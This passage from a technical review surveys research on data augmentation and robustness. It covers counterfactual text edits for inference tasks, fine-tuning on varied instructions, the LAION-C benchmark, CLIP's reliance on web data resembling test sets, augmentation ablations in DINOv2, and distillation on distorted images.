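BERT's accuracy on unedited film reviews fell from 90.2% to 88.5%, so higher clean accuracy can't explain its gains. The other three model types also improved in nearly every case.

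Counterfactual augmentation did not carry over to the inference task. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on 8,300 sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on short scene descriptions, and tested it on MNLI, which draws on ten other sources. Training on mostly edited pairs worked no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs. It did beat training on the 1,700 original pairs alone, so the edits helped as extra data, but writing new pairs may cost no more than editing old ones. The edited set also contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set.

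### Why edits can hide useful features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the failure to what the editors leave unchanged. Suppose the sentence "The two children are eating" correctly describes a picture of two children eating pizza. An editor makes the sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears once with each label, so it looks as uninformative as "horror" did in the film reviews. But the number matters, since changing "two" to "three" would also make the sentence false. Joshi and He prove for a linear model that editing too few of the useful features can be worse than no augmentation.

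They tested this with RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI pairs at a time. In each augmented set, half the pairs were edited copies with only one kind of edit. The table gives accuracy on test pairs by kind of edit.

| Training pairs | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed numbers | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| With replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
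| With inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Joshi and He found that training on one kind of edit improved performance on that kind but hurt it on the other three. Accuracy on MNLI rose when they mixed in more kinds without enlarging the training set.

The edits can also introduce a new shortcut. Editors often make a sentence false by adding "not" or "no", and a network may then treat these words as a sign of contradiction. On test pairs designed to expose this shortcut, accuracy was 57.5% with ordinary training and 49.6% with edited data.

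Stronger pretraining made the edits less useful. On MNLI, edited data raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Film reviews may suit the method better because they are long. Reversing a review's verdict usually means changing several opinions, so one edited review covers more features than one edited sentence.

### Training text written by language models

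Language models can also write counterfactuals, and their edits don't have to be minimal. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports that training on its looser, machine-written versions of film reviews worked better than training on the human edits of Kaushik and colleagues in most tests on new domains. The human edits still worked better on test reviews that people had edited in the same way.

Generated text can have flaws similar to those in generated images. The survey *Multimodal Large Language Models for Image, Text, and Speech Data Augmentation* (2025) describes generated examples that lost the details of a specialised field. When GPT-4 wrote Tamil, it often inserted words that did not fit the context. The survey recommends filtering the output and fine-tuning the generator on text from the relevant field.

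Newer comparisons do not always test new domains. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) compares newly generated examples with back-translation and paraphrasing, but only on one emotion dataset.

### Varied and noisy instructions

For large language models, a shift in wording often means a differently phrased instruction. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, scored 45 points higher with the best phrasing than with the worst. The paper concludes that standard fine-tuning on instructions raises average scores but does not remove most of this sensitivity.

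Fine-tuning on one task can make a model less sensitive to how instructions are worded, even if the training instruction never varies. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measures sensitivity as the standard deviation of a model's score over several phrasings. Scores of 60, 70 and 80 would give a sensitivity of 10. Choi trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction. Sensitivity to other phrasings fell by 54 to 71% in the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model was less sensitive to begin with and showed no reliable change.

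A fair test of fine-tuning on varied instructions should therefore compare it with fine-tuning on one instruction. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) made this comparison in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, using four models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The models trained on 48 datasets and were tested on 11 others, from kinds of task not seen in training. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the correct answer.

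| Model | Worst phrasing, trained on one instruction per dataset | Worst phrasing, trained on varied instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.210 | 0.363 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.308 | 0.449 |

The small models improved considerably, but several methods lowered the worst score on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Across all methods and models, the gap between the best and worst phrasing remained at 40 to 57% of performance.

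Results also depended on how the instructions were grouped, and were usually best with one phrasing per batch. When all phrasings of an example shared a batch, they pulled 57 to 64% of the parameters in conflicting directions. Adding a consistency loss similar to AugMix's rarely beat varying the instructions alone. The loss made predictions agree on familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new ones.

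Noise in the instructions seems to matter less, at least for a large model. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored about the same whether none or all of its training instructions were noisy. Most differences were about a point or less, and scores tended to be slightly higher with noise.

The clearest gain comes from robot control. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. After extra training that included reworded instructions, the model's success rate on new phrasings was 27.2 percentage points higher than after equally long extra training without them. Success rates on the original instructions were about the same. In a second test, the gain on new phrasings was only 4.8 points. Adding a consistency loss brought no measurable further gain in either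 test.

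## Does augmentation still matter for models pretrained on web-scale data?

Most of the image results so far come from networks trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. Many current vision models first train on hundreds of millions of web images, which already include blurry snapshots, foggy streets, heavy compression, paintings and cartoons. Older robustness tests may therefore contain little that is new to these models, and augmentation may add little to data already this varied.

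Direct comparisons of web-scale models trained with and without augmentation are scarce. Augmentation still brings small gains in pretraining, although cropping alone does almost as well once the training set is large enough. Few results compare fine-tuning with and without augmentation.

### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the web collection LAION-400M for pictures resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found examples. A model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already met blur and noise. ImageNet-C-bar has a similar weakness, since its corruptions only had to look unlike those in ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues therefore designed six highly artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

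- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- **Vertical lines** redraw the picture in short, bent strokes.
- **Glitches** shift parts of the picture sideways and separate its colours.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- **Geometric shapes** cover the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and squares.
- **Stickers** are 100 to 1,200 small pieces of other photographs.

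The Fréchet inception distance compares the average and spread of image features in two collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. This supports the claim that LAION-C's images are less familiar to models trained on web data, but the measure compares whole collections. Mintun and colleagues found that a few similar training images can be enough to help a model, so rare matches in the web data could still matter.

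Li and colleagues then compared 58 models with 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 broad classes. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. The last two columns show one vision transformer before and after training on the same six distortions.

| Distortion | Best observer | Best model | Transformer, before | Transformer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
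| Mosaic | 58.0% | 53.6% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 78.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The best models roughly matched the best observers on the first three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. Across all six distortions, the top model, a large vision transformer called EVA, scored 67.5%, compared with 47.0% for the average observer. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%. Both of these models are now old, and there seem to be no published LAION-C scores for the leading models of 2026.

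Li and colleagues suggest that training with hidden image patches, as EVA does, may help when shapes or stickers cover the object. BEiT-v2 also trains with hidden patches, but it scored only 11.8% on shapes, compared with 43.8% on stickers, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

The evidence on ordinary augmentation is suggestive but mixed. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%, even though its training recipe includes RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. But a vision transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21K with strong augmentation scored 47.1%, compared with 36.4% for one pretrained on LAION that had almost the same clean accuracy. The two transformers also differ in image resolution and patch size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation.

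Training on the distortions raised the transformer's average accuracy on them from about 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The distorted images therefore still contain enough information to classify most of them. The accuracies for shapes and stickers before this training are uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by strength gives different averages, about 12% and 45%. Since the network trained on every distortion in the test, the experiment doesn't measure transfer to a new one. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, because doing so would spoil it as a test.

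### Has CLIP already seen the test conditions?

CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained together to give similar features to an image and its caption. To classify a photograph, it picks the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", matches best. The original CLIP models were about 6 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12 points.

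Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the captions, the text descriptions used for classification, and the training loss. Augmentation was not among them. To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained CLIP on the pairs. The resulting model had about the same effective robustness as ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so captions alone were not the cause. They concluded that the variety of the training images explained almost all of CLIP's robustness, consistent with what Taori and colleagues found in 2020.

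Varied images might teach a network features that work under new conditions, or they might simply include the test conditions. The same question arises for Whisper, which became robust through varied recordings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested the second possibility by removing web images that closely resembled the test images. They removed a web image x if, for at least one test image t,

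$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z),$$

where s measures the similarity of two images' features and z runs over ImageNet's training images. Suppose the closest ImageNet picture to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6. The program then removes a web sketch with a similarity of 0.8 but keeps one with 0.5.

They trained CLIP from scratch on ImageNet and what remained of about 200 million web images. ImageNet-Sketch, in the table, contains black-and-white drawings of ImageNet classes.

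| Web images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch (8.3 million) | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Close to ImageNet-R (5.7 million) | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Close to any of six test sets (12.4 million) | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the training images closest to the test images lowered CLIP's accuracy by about six points at most. A network trained only on ImageNet with the same clean accuracy would reach only about 14% on the sketches, so close matches explain a small part of CLIP's advantage. But many other drawings remained in the training data, so CLIP could still learn what drawings look like from a sketch of a cat and use that to recognize a sketch of a dog.

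A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed drawings and other renditions altogether. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and it found at least 11 million renditions in the reduced collection from 2023. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and removed misplaced pictures from the test sets.

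| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample. The strict filter had also discarded many ambiguous images, but their absence is unlikely to have caused part of the loss, because swapping in renditions restored the accuracy (second row). The proportional loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

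CLIP's success on art therefore depends heavily on the art in its training data. The network trained only on photographs had the same effective robustness as ordinary CLIP on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, so CLIP's robustness on those tests does not depend on art. Some overlap between the training data and those tests may remain, because web photographs probably include many odd angles and cluttered rooms.

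Models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions in their training set to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A model trained on many ordinary photographs may therefore need only a modest number of examples of a condition missing from those photographs.

### Augmentation in pretraining

Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, measured what augmentation adds at web scale. They started with a CLIP model trained on 2.3 billion captioned images and improved its training recipe one step at a time. One step added strong random cropping, changes of brightness and saturation, and mirroring. It raised average accuracy on ImageNet and five shifted test sets by 0.7 points. ObjectNet, one of the shifted sets, gained 2.4 points, so ImageNet and the other four shifted sets gained less than 0.4 points on average.

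Other steps helped the average more. Using larger images at the end of training added 1.4 points, and doubling the batch size added 1.1. These are gains in plain accuracy, and each depends partly on the order of the steps.

The largest finished model was trained on 5.4 billion captioned images and 22 million videos. It scored 96.5% on ImageNet-R and 92.6% on ImageNet-A, compared with 46.8% and 3.9% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix. Augmentation accounts for very little of that difference. The ImageNet-R score is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar styles, because web images include many renditions.

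Augmentation plays a larger part in self-supervised learning, which uses neither labels nor captions. DINOv2, for example, is trained to produce similar features for differently altered views of one image. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues removed DINOv2's colour changes, blurring, mirroring and random resizing, leaving only fixed-size crops and hidden patches. When they trained on 142 million images, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.4% to 83.4%.

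Moutakanni and colleagues also tried applying the same colour edits to every view of an image, so the network still saw more varied pictures but was no longer trained to ignore colour. It scored 1.3 points lower than with full augmentation when trained on ImageNet, 1.0 lower on the larger ImageNet-22k and 0.4 lower on the 142 million images. They conclude that augmentation helps mainly by enlarging the training set, so more real images can replace much of it. Augmentation remained useful for short training runs, and for larger networks, where leaving out the hand-designed edits lowered scores by up to 1.5 points.

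Removing the augmentations usually helped on unfamiliar kinds of images. The table shows results for a network pretrained on ImageNet-22k. The X-ray scores are the percent chance that the model ranks a random image with a disease above a random image without it.

| New domain | Full augmentation | Crops and hidden patches only |
|---|---|---|
| Aerial images, fire risk (accuracy) | 59.0% | 60.9% |
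| Aerial images, type of scene (accuracy) | 91.9% | 92.3% |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| Chest X-rays, VinDr | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Chest X-rays, NIH-14 | 72.5 | 74.2 |

One possible reason is that edits designed for everyday photographs trained the network to ignore details that matter in these domains. Wiles and colleagues also found that colour changes harmed performance on tumour slides. However, Moutakanni and colleagues trained a final layer on labelled images from each new domain, so the table shows how useful the features are, not how well the model would do in a hospital that supplied no training labels.

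### Fine-tuning and adaptation at test time

Fine-tuning, or training a model further for a particular task, can make it less robust. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that fine-tuning often makes CLIP notably less robust, and Fang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. One remedy is to average each parameter's values from before and after fine-tuning. Early work found that this improved both clean accuracy and robustness, and *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* reports further gains from combining it with a penalty during fine-tuning.

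Comparisons that show whether generic augmentation also prevents this loss are hard to find. The closest evidence is that Gao and colleagues' targeted augmentations improved a fine-tuned CLIP by only one or two points on new hospitals and cameras, much less than they improved older networks.

Augmentation can also help adapt a model at test time, by making several altered copies of a test image and adjusting CLIP slightly based on its predictions for them. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that AugMix was little or no better than random cropping and mirroring on most shifts, and that it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A and the food-photo dataset Food-101. This doesn't rule out a benefit from AugMix in training, where the network has much longer to learn from the altered images.

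### Distillation on distorted images

In distillation, a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, start with two copies of one pretrained vision transformer. The teacher stays fixed and processes the clean image, while the student processes a distorted version and learns to produce the same features:

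$$L=\|h_S-h_T\|^2+\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\|h_S^p-h_T^p\|^2+50\,L_{\text{attn}}.$$

Here $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the student's and teacher's features for the whole image, and $h_S^p$ and $h_T^p$ are their features for patch p. The last term penalises differences in how much weight the two networks give to each patch. Like AugMix's consistency loss, this loss rewards agreement between versions of an image, but the clean version's features cannot change to match those of the distorted version.

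After distillation, the student trains on labelled images with the same distortion. The table compares its accuracy with that of a network trained without distillation.

| Distortion in training and test | ImageNet-100: without distillation | with distillation | Tumour slides: without distillation | with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pixels missing | 78.3% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 76.0% |
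| Strong noise | 82.6% | 84.6% | 55.9% | 65.2% |
| Strong blur | 80.1% | 83.9% | 59.7% | 74.8% |

Distillation helped in every case, most of all on the tumour slides, a two-class task where random guessing would score about 50%. It also remained ahead on ImageNet-100 when the test distortion was stronger than in training. Part of the gain may come from extra training, since the student made 25 passes through the distorted images before it was trained on any labels.

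On ImageNet-100, an earlier distillation method built on CLIP scored 83.9% with missing pixels, higher than the transformer of Alexis and colleagues, but it scored lower than the transformer with strong noise (77.5%) and strong blur (78.7%). CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, while the transformer was pretrained only on ImageNet. The networks also differ in design, so these scores do not isolate the effect of web data.

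Each student handles only the type of distortion it was trained on. Alexis and colleagues leave a single network for unknown or mixed distortions to future work.
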